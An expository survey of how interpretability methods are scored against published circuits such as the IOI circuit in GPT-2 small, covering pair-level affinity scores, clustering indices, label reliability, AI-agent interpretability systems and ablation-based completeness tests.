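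For example, a writer uses direction 1 with strength 10 and direction 2 with strength 1. One reader uses direction 1 with strength 10 and direction 3 with strength 1, and another uses direction 2 with strength 1 and direction 3 with strength 10. Each reader shares exactly one of its two directions with the writer, so the projection kernel is 1 for both, but the Composition Score is 0.99 for the first reader and 0.01 for the second. This sensitivity to strength is a fault only if strength doesn't matter to the question, and for the flow of information it presumably does. The score also depends on how the weights are written. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, found that it changes substantially when a standard preprocessing step simplifies the weights.

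The first comparison of the two measures used a two-layer model with only attention heads, where induction heads are known to use the output of previous-token heads. The kernel was large only for the two pairs that link the top induction head to the two previous-token heads. The Composition Score was large for just one of these pairs and fairly high for many other pairs.

In GPT-2 small, the two measures rank pairs of heads similarly overall, with rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.89. Among pairs in the top 3% on either measure, the correlations fall to between −0.25 and 0.19. Some of that drop is inevitable because this selection includes many pairs that score high on only one measure. Still, the choice of measure matters to anyone who looks only at the strongest links.

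Yamagiwa and colleagues did look at the strongest links, the top 20 for each way in which one head can feed another. Where the kernel compares the earlier head's output with the later head's query, they single out five:

- from the S-inhibition head 8.10 to the name mover 9.6
- from 8.10 to the backup 10.1
- from 8.10 to the backup 10.6
- from the name mover 10.0 to the backup 11.2
- from the negative name mover 10.7 to the other negative name mover, 11.10

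The links from head 8.10 fit the published account of the circuit, in which S-inhibition heads steer the attention of the name movers. With keys instead of queries, previous-token heads link to induction heads, as expected. With values, the strongest links rarely join two heads with a known class. The top Composition Score links involve 16 heads with a known class and 30 without one. Yamagiwa and colleagues conclude that the kernel shows the known structure more clearly than the Composition Score does.

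All five links join heads in the IOI circuit, but only the last joins two heads of the same class. This is expected of a measure of communication, since heads in a circuit mostly pass information to heads with a different function. If shared classes were the labels, the other four links would count as mistakes. The top 20 are also a tiny sample of the 9,504 pairs of an earlier and a later head in GPT-2 small. The pair-level score covers the whole ranking, since a measure could get the top 20 right and still order the rest badly.

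### The results by class

The class sizes determine the number of positive pairs in the table below. Each of the four scores is an average over four sets of prompts. Gong and colleagues compared each class with other active heads.

| Class | Positive pairs | Single-ablation similarity | Synergy | Co-activation | Projection kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 3 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.32 | 0.59 |
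| Previous-token | 1 | 0.68 | 0.87 | 0.61 | 0.73 |
| Induction | 6 | 0.73 | 0.94 | 0.75 | 0.89 |
| S-inhibition | 6 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Name mover | 3 | 0.34 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Negative name mover | 1 | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Backup name mover | 28 | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.79 |

No affinity is best for every class of head. Synergy is best for the three classes that work early in the circuit, while co-activation is best for the S-inhibition heads and the name movers. Gong and colleagues interpret this to mean that synergy suits heads that move information about tokens between positions, and co-activation suits heads that write at the same place at the same time.

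The projection kernel leads only for the backups, yet its average over the seven classes is the highest, at 0.78. Synergy averages 0.76, co-activation 0.74 and single-ablation similarity 0.67. That is a respectable result for a measure that never runs the model. The averages change if every positive pair counts equally, because 28 of the 48 pairs are pairs of backups. Synergy then drops to 0.51, which is chance, and single-ablation similarity to 0.53, while co-activation and the kernel stay at 0.75 and 0.79. (The negatives differ somewhat from class to class, so these weighted figures are only approximate.)

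Gong and colleagues repeated part of the comparison on twelve models, including GPT-2 small. Very few models have published head classes, so the researchers labelled heads by their attention patterns on sequences of random tokens that occur twice.

| Class | Mean synergy score | Mean co-activation score | Models in which synergy is higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.75 | 0.52 | 11 of 12 |
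| Previous-token | 0.56 | 0.43 | 10 of 12 |
| Induction | 0.48 | 0.92 | 0 of 12 |

The advantage of synergy for duplicate-token heads is reasonably well supported. The evidence is weaker for previous-token heads. Synergy scores higher than co-activation in ten of twelve models, but its mean score is only slightly above chance, and in two of those ten models it scores below 0.5.

For induction heads, the result is reversed. On GPT-2 small, synergy falls from 0.94 in the first table to 0.48 here, which is about chance, while co-activation rises from 0.75 to 0.94. Gong and colleagues attribute the high co-activation scores to the text. A repeated random sequence activates every induction head at once, so their activity rises and falls together. That is plausible, but the labels for what is nominally the same class changed along with the text, and the comparison can't separate the two effects.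 A pair-level score therefore depends on the prompts and labels as well as the affinity, so 0.94 is not a property of synergy alone.

The current version of the paper no longer includes the pair-level analysis, though it still compares CoAx with co-activation in its tests on the backups. Gong and colleagues may have dropped the tables because the paper is now mainly about finding backups, but the figures in them are best treated as preliminary.

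### How much evidence 48 pairs contain

The circuit has 325 pairs, but most classes have very few positive pairs, and two have only one. With a single positive pair, the ROC AUC is the share of negative pairs that rank below it. Synergy's ROC AUC of 0.87 for previous-token heads means that the one positive pair, 2.2 with 4.11, ranked above 87% of the negative pairs on average. Running four sets of prompts shows how stable that ranking is, but only for this one pair.

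A disputed label affects a pair-level score more than a node-level score. For example, Yamagiwa and colleagues could not fully reproduce the list of duplicate-token heads and replaced head 0.10 with head 0.5. This changes one of the three heads but two of the three positive pairs.

The pairs also aren't independent. Each backup head occurs in seven of the 28 backup pairs, so one unusual head can shift the scores of a quarter of them. Some heads have a high affinity with almost all others. In the projection kernel results for GPT-2 small, head 4.7 has large values with many later heads, although it belongs to none of the seven IOI classes. If a class contains such heads, its pairs will rank highly even if the heads in them have no particular connection to each other.

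In an extreme case, the score can be nearly perfect even though the affinity contains no information about which heads belong together. Suppose the six heads A to F have strengths from 6 down to 1, and the affinity of a pair is the sum of its two strengths. If the class is A, B and C and all other pairs are negatives, the score is 35.5/36, or 0.99, because the only imperfect comparison is a tie.

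A researcher might test whether 0.99 could be luck by shuffling the labels, as Gong and colleagues did for their node-level score. Shuffling over pairs means marking any three of the 15 pairs as positive. Two of the 455 ways to do this score as well as the real labels, which gives a probability of about 0.4%. But most of the 455 don't correspond to any class, because if AB and AC are positive, BC must be too. Shuffling over heads means choosing three of the six heads as the class and deriving the pairs from them. Only the real one of the 20 possible choices scores this high, so the probability is 5%, more than ten times as large.

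For this reason, labels should be shuffled over heads. There are 2,600 ways to choose a three-head class from the 26 heads of the IOI circuit, but about 5.7 million ways to choose three pairs from the 325 possible pairs, and this difference grows with the number of heads. Shuffling over heads doesn't remove the effect of strength, because a class of strong heads would score higher than most random classes. A stricter test would draw the random classes from heads of similar strength.

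Components in the same class also tend to be at similar depths. In the IOI circuit, all the induction heads are in layers 5 and 6, and all the S-inhibition heads are in layers 7 and 8. A pair could therefore be scored by depth alone, giving closer layers a higher affinity. The last column below shows how well this rule does on the 26 heads. A pair counts as negative if exactly one member is in the class, and ties get half a point.

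| Class | Best of the four affinities | Closeness of layers |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Previous-token | 0.87 | 0.86 |
| Induction | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| S-inhibition | 0.86 | 0.96 |
| Name mover | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Negative name mover | 0.98 | 0.74 |
| Backup name mover | 0.79 | 0.84 |

The last column averages 0.87, higher than any of the four affinities. The columns aren't strictly comparable, since Gong and colleagues used active heads as the comparison set and the rule here uses only the 26 members of the circuit. But the rule uses only each head's layer, and it does about as well as the best affinity for each class, chosen after seeing the scores. The ablation and activity measures are clearly ahead only for the two kinds of name mover that write to the output in the intact model. A high pair-level score is weak evidence for a shared function until it clearly beats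 this rule on the same pairs.

### What a high affinity means

Even an affinity that outperforms such rules may measure the wrong relation. Two heads can be related because either one can do the job, or because neither can do it without the other. In the IOI circuit, the first relation should occur mostly within a class, or between the name movers and their backups. The second should be common between classes, since a name mover is of little use unless the S-inhibition heads direct its attention. Synergy does not include the sign that distinguishes the two relations, so if the labels are head classes, it will also give high affinities to many negative pairs.

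Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues (2026), in *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, keep the two relations apart. They measure the model's loss, meaning how wrong its output is, while some components keep their real values and the rest get values from other inputs. Let *C* be a set of components that keep their real values, and *L*(*C*) the resulting loss. For two further components *i* and *j* they compute

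Δ(*C*) = *L*(*C* + *i*) + *L*(*C* + *j*) − *L*(*C* + *i* + *j*) − *L*(*C*)

If the loss is 1 with neither component present and 0 with either or both, then Δ = 0 + 0 − 0 − 1 = −1, and the pair is redundant. If the loss is 1 unless both are present, then Δ = 1 + 1 − 0 − 1 = +1, which Aghilar and colleagues call synergy. They use the word more narrowly than Gong and colleagues do, because they exclude redundant pairs.

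The result can depend on *C*, so they repeat the calculation for different choices of *C*. They record the largest positive value as the pair's synergy and the size of the most negative value as its redundancy. They keep the two values separate because a pair can have both synergy and redundancy, which a single signed number would not show.

Aghilar and colleagues illustrate the need for this with a model that takes three random bits and outputs 1 if an odd number of them are 1. If even one bit is replaced with a random value, the output is wrong half the time, so the loss is 0.5 unless all three bits are real. For a pair of bits, Δ = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when the third bit is replaced, so the two seem unrelated. When the third bit is real, Δ = 0.5 + 0.5 − 0 − 0.5 = 0.5. They prove that, in this example, several established scores for pairs are exactly zero, while others spread the three-way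 effect over the pairs and no longer show what kind of relation it is.

Aghilar and colleagues also applied their method to ten heads of the IOI circuit, few enough to run all 1,024 combinations. They report that the method separates redundant backup heads from pairs of heads that depend on each other. This fits the expected pattern, but ten heads are too few to establish it for all seven classes.

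A third component can hide the relation between two others, which probably explains the lowest score in the table by class, the 0.29 of synergy for the backups. Suppose that a name mover and two backups can each supply the whole answer. Ablating one or both backups then has no effect, because the name mover is still there, so the synergy of the backups is zero. If the name mover is removed first, ablating both backups wipes out the answer, while ablating only one does nothing. The two backups are perfectly redundant, but no test of those two alone can show this in the intact model.

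One result from the node-level experiments supports this explanation. Gong and colleagues tried a version of CoAx that uses only the interactions between a candidate and one name mover at a time, and it still found the eight backups with an AUC of 0.927, compared with 0.941 for the full method. Synergy measures the same kind of interaction. These interactions connect the backups to the name movers, which the published circuit puts in a different class, so with classes as labels every one of those connections is a negative pair. Synergy may therefore have scored 0.29 because it linked the backups to the name movers they replace, rather than because it missed them. Measuring synergy after removing the name movers would be a fairer test of whether the backups belong with each other.

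For the same reason, a low pair-level score can't show that a set of heads doesn't work together. Showing this requires an experiment on the whole group, such as ablating all its members at once.

### Scores for a finished grouping

Many methods return groups instead of affinities, and there are older scores for that case which also count pairs. The Rand index is the share of all pairs on which the method and the reference agree, whether they both put the pair together or both keep it apart. Pairwise F1 ignores the pairs that both keep apart. It combines precision, the share of the method's same-group pairs that are right, with recall, the share of the true same-group pairs that the method finds. (Silhouette scores, by contrast, use no reference labels.)

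In the earlier example of six heads, the true classes are ABC and DEF. If a method returns the groups AB and CDEF, four of its seven same-group pairs are right (AB, DE, DF and EF) and three are wrong. It misses AC and BC, and correctly keeps six pairs apart. The Rand index is 10/15, or 0.67, and the pairwise F1 is 8/13, or 0.62.

The Rand index has a serious flaw when most pairs are negative. A method that puts each of the 26 IOI heads in a group of its own has found nothing, yet it agrees with the reference on all 277 pairs of heads from different classes. Its Rand index is 277/325, or 0.85. The adjusted Rand index corrects for this by comparing the number of correct same-group pairs with the number expected by chance:

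adjusted Rand index = (correct − expected) / (maximum − expected)

The expected number is the product of the method's and the reference's counts of same-group pairs, divided by the total number of pairs. The maximum is the average of those two counts. In the six-head example, the expected number is 7 × 6 / 15 = 2.8 and the maximum is 6.5, so the index is (4 − 2.8)/(6.5 − 2.8), or 0.32. For the 26 separate heads, the index is 0. Shuffling the heads among groups of the same sizes gives the expected number on average, so the index already includes the right shuffled baseline.

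Unlike all of these, the pair-level ROC AUC doesn't need a finished grouping, so it doesn't depend on the algorithm or threshold that turns affinities into groups. But a good score doesn't guarantee usable groups. If component A has a high affinity with B, and B with C, but A has a low affinity with C, the researcher still has to decide how to group them.

None of these scores corrects for class size. Suppose one method finds the backup class and leaves every other head on its own, while another finds the other six classes but leaves the eight backups on their own. Neither groups heads from different classes. The first method gets 28 of the 48 true pairs and an F1 of 0.74. The second gets only 20 pairs and an F1 of 0.59, although it recovers six of the seven classes. The adjusted Rand index is also higher for the first method, as would be a ROC AUC that pooled all the pairs. When class sizes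 are this uneven, a separate score for each class is more informative than any single number.

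## How reliable the reference circuit is

Every score so far assumes the published circuit is correct. Conmy and colleagues, whose evaluation made comparison with published circuits standard, call this comparison an imperfect metric, and their account of how researchers find a circuit shows why. The researchers pick a behaviour, write prompts that bring it out, choose a way to measure it and decide how finely to divide the network. Then they ablate one part after another and discard whatever seems unnecessary. If the explanation doesn't satisfy them, they change the prompts or the division and repeat the steps. The published circuit depends on all these choices and on when the researchers stopped, so it can include components that contribute nothing and leave out others that matter.

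### How wrong labels change the score

Suppose a method finds every real backup in the IOI circuit, but one of the eight published backups isn't really a backup, and the method puts that head in the middle of its ranking. Seven positives then rank above all the non-members and the eighth above half of them, so the ROC AUC is 7.5/8, or 0.94. That is about what CoAx scores. (A single wrong label can't be the whole explanation for CoAx, though, because half of its top eight heads aren't on the list.)

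Members missing from the reference circuit lower the ROC AUC less. If the eight labels are right, but Wang and colleagues overlooked two more backups that the method ranks first, each published backup still ranks above 131 of the 133 supposed non-members, and the ROC AUC is 0.985. But the top eight now contain only six published backups, so a reader who checks them will think the method made two mistakes.

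Errors in the labels can also raise a score. ACDC is designed to imitate how researchers search for circuits. If self-repair hides a component from that kind of search, the researchers will leave it out of the circuit and ACDC will probably leave it out too. The shared mistake then counts as a correct rejection.

### Heads that don't fit their labels

Few researchers recheck old labels. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did so almost by accident in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They had built an AI system that explains the heads of a circuit, and they looked into cases where its explanation differed from the published one.

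The published IOI circuit of Pythia-160M, a model similar in size to GPT-2 small, has a single previous-token head, 2.6. On 150 examples of ordinary text, that head attended most to the previous token in only 42% of cases. This makes "previous-token head" a doubtful description of the head in general, though the label may still be correct on IOI prompts, where the head may behave differently.

The other case is a circuit for entity tracking in the larger model LLaMA-7B. Each prompt lists which object is in which box, followed by a question about one box. The published circuit includes 40 "value fetcher" heads, which are supposed to attend to the right object and copy it to the output. Haklay and colleagues checked each head on 500 prompts. Head 15.5 attended most strongly to the right object in 90% of the prompts, and head 14.13 did so in 2%. Twenty-eight of the 40 heads were below 50%. For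 five of them, the output pointed most strongly to a wrong object in more than half of the prompts.

These tests are crude. A prompt mentions several objects, so a head that picks the right one 30% of the time may still be doing better than chance, and many unreliable heads can together give a reliable answer. Still, it seems unlikely that all 40 value fetchers do the same job equally well. This matters a lot for a pair-level score because they make up 780 of the circuit's 890 same-group pairs. The other three groups overlap. Head 11.23 is in all three and head 12.23 is in two, but the pair-level scores described earlier assign each head to only one group.

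### Labels that come from the same measurement

A correct label can also be uninformative if the method being scored repeats the measurement that produced the label. The clearest case is the ranking by change in direct effect, which closely follows how Wang and colleagues identified the backup heads. This ranking was better than CoAx at recovering those heads and also had higher average precision (0.620 compared with 0.557). It would do well even if the original measurement had picked out the wrong heads.

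The second set of labels, which Gong and colleagues made without ablating the name movers, is a partial answer. With its five heads as the positives, the direct-effect ranking scores 0.985 and CoAx scores 0.983. The direct-effect ranking leads by 0.002, compared with 0.030 on the original labels, as one would expect if the original labels favoured it. However, both gaps are imprecise because each set has so few positives.

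The new set also involved judgement calls about how many name-copying heads to consider and how close to the name movers a head could come before it was excluded. Gong and colleagues varied both choices to make 20 versions of the labels, and CoAx scored between 0.970 and 0.992 on all of them. They also compared the five presumed backup heads with control heads from the same layers that had similar effects in the intact model. With the name movers removed, ablating the presumed backups lowered the logit difference by a further 0.197, while ablating the controls raised it slightly.

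The poor result of single ablations on the new labels proves little. The definition includes only heads that contribute little in the intact model, so a score for importance in that model is almost bound to fail. The definition also favors CoAx, which subtracts a head's effect in the intact model. But the 0.983 is still informative, because the definition doesn't require the five heads to gain influence after the name movers are removed.

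The two sets of labels also differ more than the scores suggest. Together they name ten heads, but only three are in both. The new set adds heads 11.1 and 11.6. The published list, used as a ranking with its eight heads tied at the top and all others tied below, would score only 0.78 on the new labels. CoAx can score above 0.94 on both sets because placing a few heads near the top of a list of 141 is enough for a high ROC AUC, whichever of them count as members. The scores therefore can't show which list is right. Testing on another circuit can't either, because documented backup labels exist only for IOI in GPT-2 small.

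### One task, several circuits

A reference circuit usually summarises what a model does over many prompts. If the model handles some prompts differently from others, the circuit may not describe exactly what the model does on any one of them.

*Finding Highly Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) tested this by tracing a separate circuit for every prompt. Its method, ACC++, identifies what makes a head attend to a particular token. It splits what the head reads into signals. Each signal is what one earlier component writes along one direction that the head's query and key matrices respond to. ACC++ then removes the most influential signals one by one until the attention weight falls below a threshold. The trace starts with the components that directly affect the correct name's logit and works backwards from each head to the components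 that wrote the removed signals.

The 3,000 prompts comprise 100 for each combination of 15 wordings and two name orders. In one order the recipient comes first ("Mary and John went to the store, John gave"), and in the other the giver does ("John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). Franco and colleagues traced the prompts that each model answered correctly and compared the circuits by Jaccard distance, which is 1 minus the fraction of the two circuits' combined items that appear in both. For example, two ten-item circuits with six items in common have 14 distinct items in total, so their distance is 1 − 6/14, or 0.57.

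The circuits fell into groups, but not the same groups in every model:

- In GPT-2 small, they split by the order of the names.
- In Pythia-160M, they split mainly by wording, with little sign of a split by order.
- In Gemma-2 2B, a newer and larger model, neither factor separated them cleanly. Circuits for the same template were hardly more alike than circuits for any two prompts.

Franco and colleagues conclude that none of the three models uses one IOI circuit for all prompts. The strength of this conclusion depends on how circuits are compared. Prompts fall into groups most clearly when the comparison includes both the connections and the direction each one uses, and less clearly when it includes only connections or only components. Two prompts can therefore have different circuits by the first comparison while using many of the same heads.

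Still, the heads differ somewhat. For each group, Franco and colleagues choose as its representative the circuit with the smallest average distance to the others. They plot 18 heads for one GPT-2 small representative and 21 for the other, and 11 heads are in both. Ten heads of each representative are in the published IOI circuit. Name mover 9.9 is in both representatives, but name mover 9.6 is in only one. Each representative comes from a single prompt, so some of the differences may be noise in the tracing. The backups are missing, which makes sense because ACC++ traces the intact model.

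Nainani and colleagues had reached a milder conclusion about GPT-2 small in 2024. They tested the IOI circuit on variants of the prompt, including some that should break the published algorithm, and found that the model still used all of the circuit's components, with some extra connections. The two results are compatible if the model uses most of the same heads across prompts but changes the signals between them. In that case, labels for heads are more reliable than labels for connections.

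If a head matters for only one order of the names, a circuit based on both orders may include it, and a method run only on prompts with the other order will lose points for correctly leaving it out. In the standard prompts that Gong and colleagues use, the recipient's name always comes first. CoAx scored 0.94 on these prompts, and 0.93 and 0.92 on two other wordings ("After … arrived at the …" and "While … were at the …"), so the wording evidently makes little difference to this node-level score. Reversing the names would be a harder test for GPT-2 small.

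### Groupings made by AI agents

Unlike the methods so far, the system that Haklay and colleagues built is given a circuit's members and has to work out what each one does and which belong together. An agent based on the language model Claude Opus 4.1 studies one component at a time. It can look at where a head attends, patch in outputs from other prompts and translate a head's output into the tokens it promotes. It proposes hypotheses, chooses further experiments and then writes a description. Claude then groups the components by comparing their descriptions.

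Haklay and colleagues compared the results with six published circuits. They scored the descriptions by having another language model, GPT-5, match each one to a group in the published explanation. They scored the grouping by component assignment accuracy, which pairs each of the system's groups with at most one published group so that as many components as possible match, then reports the share that match. In the earlier example, where the true classes are ABC and DEF and the method returns AB and CDEF, five of the six heads match, so the accuracy is 0.83. The adjusted Rand index for the same grouping was only 0.32.

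Assignment accuracy has no correction for chance, and some of the published groupings are easy to reproduce. The greater-than circuit, for example, is divided into just two groups, its eight heads and its four MLP layers. A system that put all twelve components in one group would score 0.67, and it could score 1 without running any experiments if it simply separated the heads from the MLP layers.

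The agent's results came fairly close to the published explanations but usually didn't match them perfectly. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per component, yet it did about as well as a simpler system in which Claude saw a fixed set of results once and couldn't request more. One possible reason is that the scores depend only on the final answer, so testing a hypothesis on new prompts earns no credit. Another is that Claude may already have known some of the answers.

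### Answers from memory

Haklay and colleagues asked Claude, with no tools or web access, what it knew about the IOI circuit. Claude named the paper and the classes of heads. Their comparison leaves out the eight backup heads, and Claude's printed answer includes 16 of the remaining 18. It omits the two negative name movers and adds one head, 1.4, that isn't in the circuit. If GPT-2 small's 144 heads were ranked with the heads Claude listed tied at the top, the ranking would have a ROC AUC of 0.94 for the 18 heads in the comparison.

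GPT-5, the judge, had also memorized parts of the circuit, though with more mistakes. For example, it listed 0.1 and 0.10 as previous-token heads, when they are duplicate-token heads.

The memorised answer was hard to spot in the system's work. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, and most of its descriptions didn't use the published terms, though one description of head 9.9 contained the words "name mover". Its groupings were also imperfect, so a researcher couldn't have detected the memorisation from a suspiciously high score.

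To find out how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself, in a proportion α that ranged from 0 (only the real result) to 1 (only the shuffled copy). The accuracy of Claude's descriptions hardly changed at lower values of α but fell substantially above 0.7. If Claude had just recited the circuit, the noise shouldn't have mattered, so memory can't explain all of its accuracy.

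The flat part of the curve is harder to interpret because Claude might have relied on memory or might have recognized the pattern despite the noise. Suppose a head gives 80% of its attention to the right name. At α = 0.5, the name still gets at least 40%, and a random token usually gets another 40%. Over ten prompts, the random token keeps changing while the right name consistently gets attention, so the pattern is still easy to see.

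A model can also match a published explanation by informed guessing, even if it hasn't memorised the circuit. When asked about the entity-tracking circuit, Claude said it had no specific knowledge of it, but then sketched an algorithm broadly like the published one. There are a limited number of plausible ways to look up what is in a box, so a match is weaker evidence than it seems.

Knowledge of the IOI circuit can influence even a formula such as the CoAx score, which can't store the circuit itself, because the people who develop methods also know the circuit. If they try several versions on the same eight backups and keep the one that scores best, they have used the labels to choose the method. Few circuits have been published, so there is seldom an unused one to test the method on.

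### A score that needs no expert labels

Haklay and colleagues propose to judge a grouping by the model's behaviour. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should not change the output much. For each pair of heads in a circuit, they swap the query and key matrices, which determine where a head attends, and measure how much the model's predictions change. They do the same with the value and output matrices, which determine what the head writes. They define the distance between two heads as the average of the two changes over 40 prompts.

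They then calculate a silhouette score. For one head, let *a* be the average distance to the other heads in its group, and *b* the average distance to the heads in the nearest other group. The head's score is

*s* = (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

For example, *s* is 0.6 when *a* = 0.2 and *b* = 0.5. The score of a grouping is the average of *s* over all heads. It can range from −1 to 1 and is about zero when heads are as close to another group as to their own.

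| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent: mean (best) | One-shot system: mean (best) | Correlation with assignment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 (0.12) | −0.08 (0.21) | 0.74 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 (0.15) | 0.00 (0.09) | 0.03 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 (0.30) | 0.00 (0.30) | 0.51 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.06) | 0.32 |
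| Entity tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 (−0.09) | −0.09 (−0.08) | 0.38 |

The published groups score higher than random ones on all five circuits, which is some evidence that the experts found real structure. But the groups' scores are low on a scale that goes up to 1, and in the coloured objects circuit, the heads are hardly closer to their own group than to another.

On three circuits, the best automated grouping scores higher than the published one. These scores can't establish whether the system improved on the experts or the measure is wrong, because the main evidence for the measure is that it tends to agree with the experts, as the last column shows. On Pythia-160M, even that agreement is missing.

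The distance may also reflect things other than a shared function. Swapping the weights of two heads that barely affect the output changes little, so the heads will look interchangeable even if they do unrelated things. Self-repair could make important heads look interchangeable too. A head's weights are also trained to read the residual stream at one layer and may work badly at another, which would make heads in neighbouring layers look alike. The random groups match the systems' groups in size but not in depth, so beating them doesn't rule out an effect of depth.

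The measure also covers only attention heads, and it needs at least two groups of them. This probably explains why the greater-than circuit, whose heads are all in one group, isn't in the table. Haklay and colleagues present the method as a proof of concept and don't claim it solves the problems they found.

### Planted circuits

Researchers can also avoid doubtful labels by building the circuit themselves. In a network made with the Tracr compiler (2023), they know which components carry out each step of the program, because the compiler put them there. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC on two such networks. One is the list-reversing transformer. The other outputs, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are the letter x. Given "a, x, b, x", it returns 0, 0.5, 0.33 and 0.5.

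Perfect labels don't guarantee a meaningful score. As described earlier for list reversal, ACDC failed with corrupted prompts but succeeded with zeros. This contrast appears in both networks, and list reversal suggests a likely reason. To reverse a list, a network has to work out positions, which are the same in any other list of the same length. Replacing them with the positions from such a list changes nothing, so ACDC discards connections that the program uses. The labels correctly include these connections, but the ablation only tests whether replacing their values changes the output.

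Compiled networks also differ from trained ones. A compiler gives each step its own place in the network and adds no redundant components, whereas the IOI circuit has backup heads, heads that work against the right answer, and several heads for most jobs. A method that fails on trained networks because of self-repair could still do very well on a compiled one.

InterpBench, a 2024 collection of networks, was meant to be more realistic. Its networks get their weights from training, but the training assigns each step of a known program to chosen components and discourages the others from influencing the output. The networks that Tan and colleagues used in 2026 also learned known programs through training. Their weights look more natural than a compiler's, but the experimenters still chose the circuit in advance. Because GCL learned from planted circuits, its high scores may partly depend on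 patterns that the planting procedure creates and that ordinary language models lack.

Gong and colleagues used planted labels for a narrower purpose in 2026, and state that their test isn't meant to be realistic. It uses simulated ablation effects with some noise, without a transformer. The test has 100 backups, whose effects grow from about 0.04 to about 0.42 when the primary components are removed, and 100 inert units, whose effects don't change. CoAx separates the two groups with a ROC AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.42 for the size of a unit's effect while the primary components are intact. More noise lowers CoAx's AUC to 0.63.

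Planting the backups removes any doubt about the labels, but it makes the test circular again, because the simulation defines a backup as a unit whose effect grows and CoAx measures that growth. The test can show how much noise the score tolerates, but not whether real backups behave this way.

The simulation underestimates how well gradients work on the real IOI circuit. Gong and colleagues varied the share of a backup's effect that points in the direction of the right answer. CoAx stayed at 0.90 throughout, but a gradient-based score fell from 0.95 when the share was 90% to 0.59 when it was 10%. In the real circuit, the share is below 1% for all eight backups, so gradients should be nearly useless there if the simulation is a good guide. Yet attribution patching, which uses gradients, reached 0.767 once the name movers were gone, and 0.911 when it compared the two conditions. A researcher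 who had only the simulation would have rejected a method that does almost as well as CoAx on the real circuit.

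## Testing a group by removing it

Researchers can use ablation in two basic ways to test whether a group of components produces a behaviour. Ablating everything outside the group tests whether the group can do the task alone, and ablating only the group tests whether the model can do the task without it. A group may pass one test and fail the other, so researchers use several criteria.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

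Wang and colleagues defined three criteria for the IOI circuit. Here, *M* is the full model, *C* is the circuit, and *F*(*X*) is the average logit difference when only the heads in *X* are intact. The symbol ∖ means "without".

Faithfulness compares the circuit with the model:

|*F*(*M*) − *F*(*C*)|

A large gap means the circuit lacks something the task needs. The gap for the IOI circuit is 0.46, as mentioned earlier. A small gap proves less, because the gap can be small even if the circuit omits every backup head or includes many useless heads.

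Completeness detects the missing backups. Choose any set *K* of heads in the circuit, ablate it in both the circuit and the model, and compare what is left:

|*F*(*C* ∖ *K*) − *F*(*M* ∖ *K*)|

This incompleteness score should be small for every *K*. In the toy model of self-repair, a circuit that contains the name movers but not the backup is perfectly faithful. But if *K* is the name movers, removing *K* leaves nothing in the circuit, while the full model still has the backup.

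A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could only try some of them. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small scores. A greedy search, which built *K* head by head to make the score as large as possible, found sets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's logit difference. The reference circuit is therefore incomplete by the strict definition. The high-scoring sets usually mixed heads from several classes and had no obvious interpretation.

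The smaller circuit of 13 heads was more faithful but did worse on completeness. Ablating random sets or whole classes of heads was enough to show this, because the model kept a much higher logit difference than the circuit did. But under the greedy search, both circuits had similarly large scores.

Minimality detects heads that contribute nothing. For every head *v* in the circuit, there has to be some set *K* of other heads whose removal makes *v* matter:

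|*F*(*C* ∖ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *F*(*C* ∖ *K*)|

The backup in the toy model shows why *K* is necessary, because ablating it matters only once the name movers have been removed as part of *K*. All heads in the IOI circuit pass, with effects of at least 1% of the model's logit difference. The test is easy to pass, though, since Wang and colleagues could choose a different *K* for each head from about 34 million possible sets.

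### Paths that can replace each other

Other researchers test completeness with a single experiment, ablating the whole circuit and checking that the model fails. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) uses this test because trying only a few sets *K* may give unreliable results. The paper also explains why standard search methods tend to return incomplete circuits.

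Suppose two components, A₁ and A₂, feed a third component, B. Chen and colleagues distinguish three cases: an AND gate, where B needs both inputs; an OR gate, where either is enough; and an ADDER gate, where each contributes its own share. A researcher can look for the inputs by noising or denoising. Noising starts from a normal run and replaces one input's value with its value from a corrupted prompt. Denoising starts from the corrupted run and restores one input's normal value.

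| Gate | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|
| AND | B fails, so the search finds the input | B still lacks the other input, so the search misses it |
| OR | The other input keeps B working, so the search misses it | B works again, so the search finds the input |
| ADDER | B weakens, so the search finds the input | B partly recovers, so the search finds the input |

Most circuit discovery uses noising, so it tends to miss part or all of an OR gate, depending on the method. ACDC permanently discards A₁ because removing it changes nothing, but then it has to keep A₂ because A₁ is gone. The resulting circuit is faithful but contains only half of the gate. Methods that use gradients in the intact model to estimate every connection's effect can miss both halves, because neither matters while the other is present.

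Chen and colleagues therefore propose running both searches. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. This works only if the two searches are equally strict. Otherwise, one of them may miss an ADDER connection that the other finds, and the connection gets the wrong label.

The gates also show that a circuit can pass either test without containing the whole mechanism. The smallest faithful circuit contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal breaks the model contains every input of the OR and ADDER gates but only one input of each AND gate.

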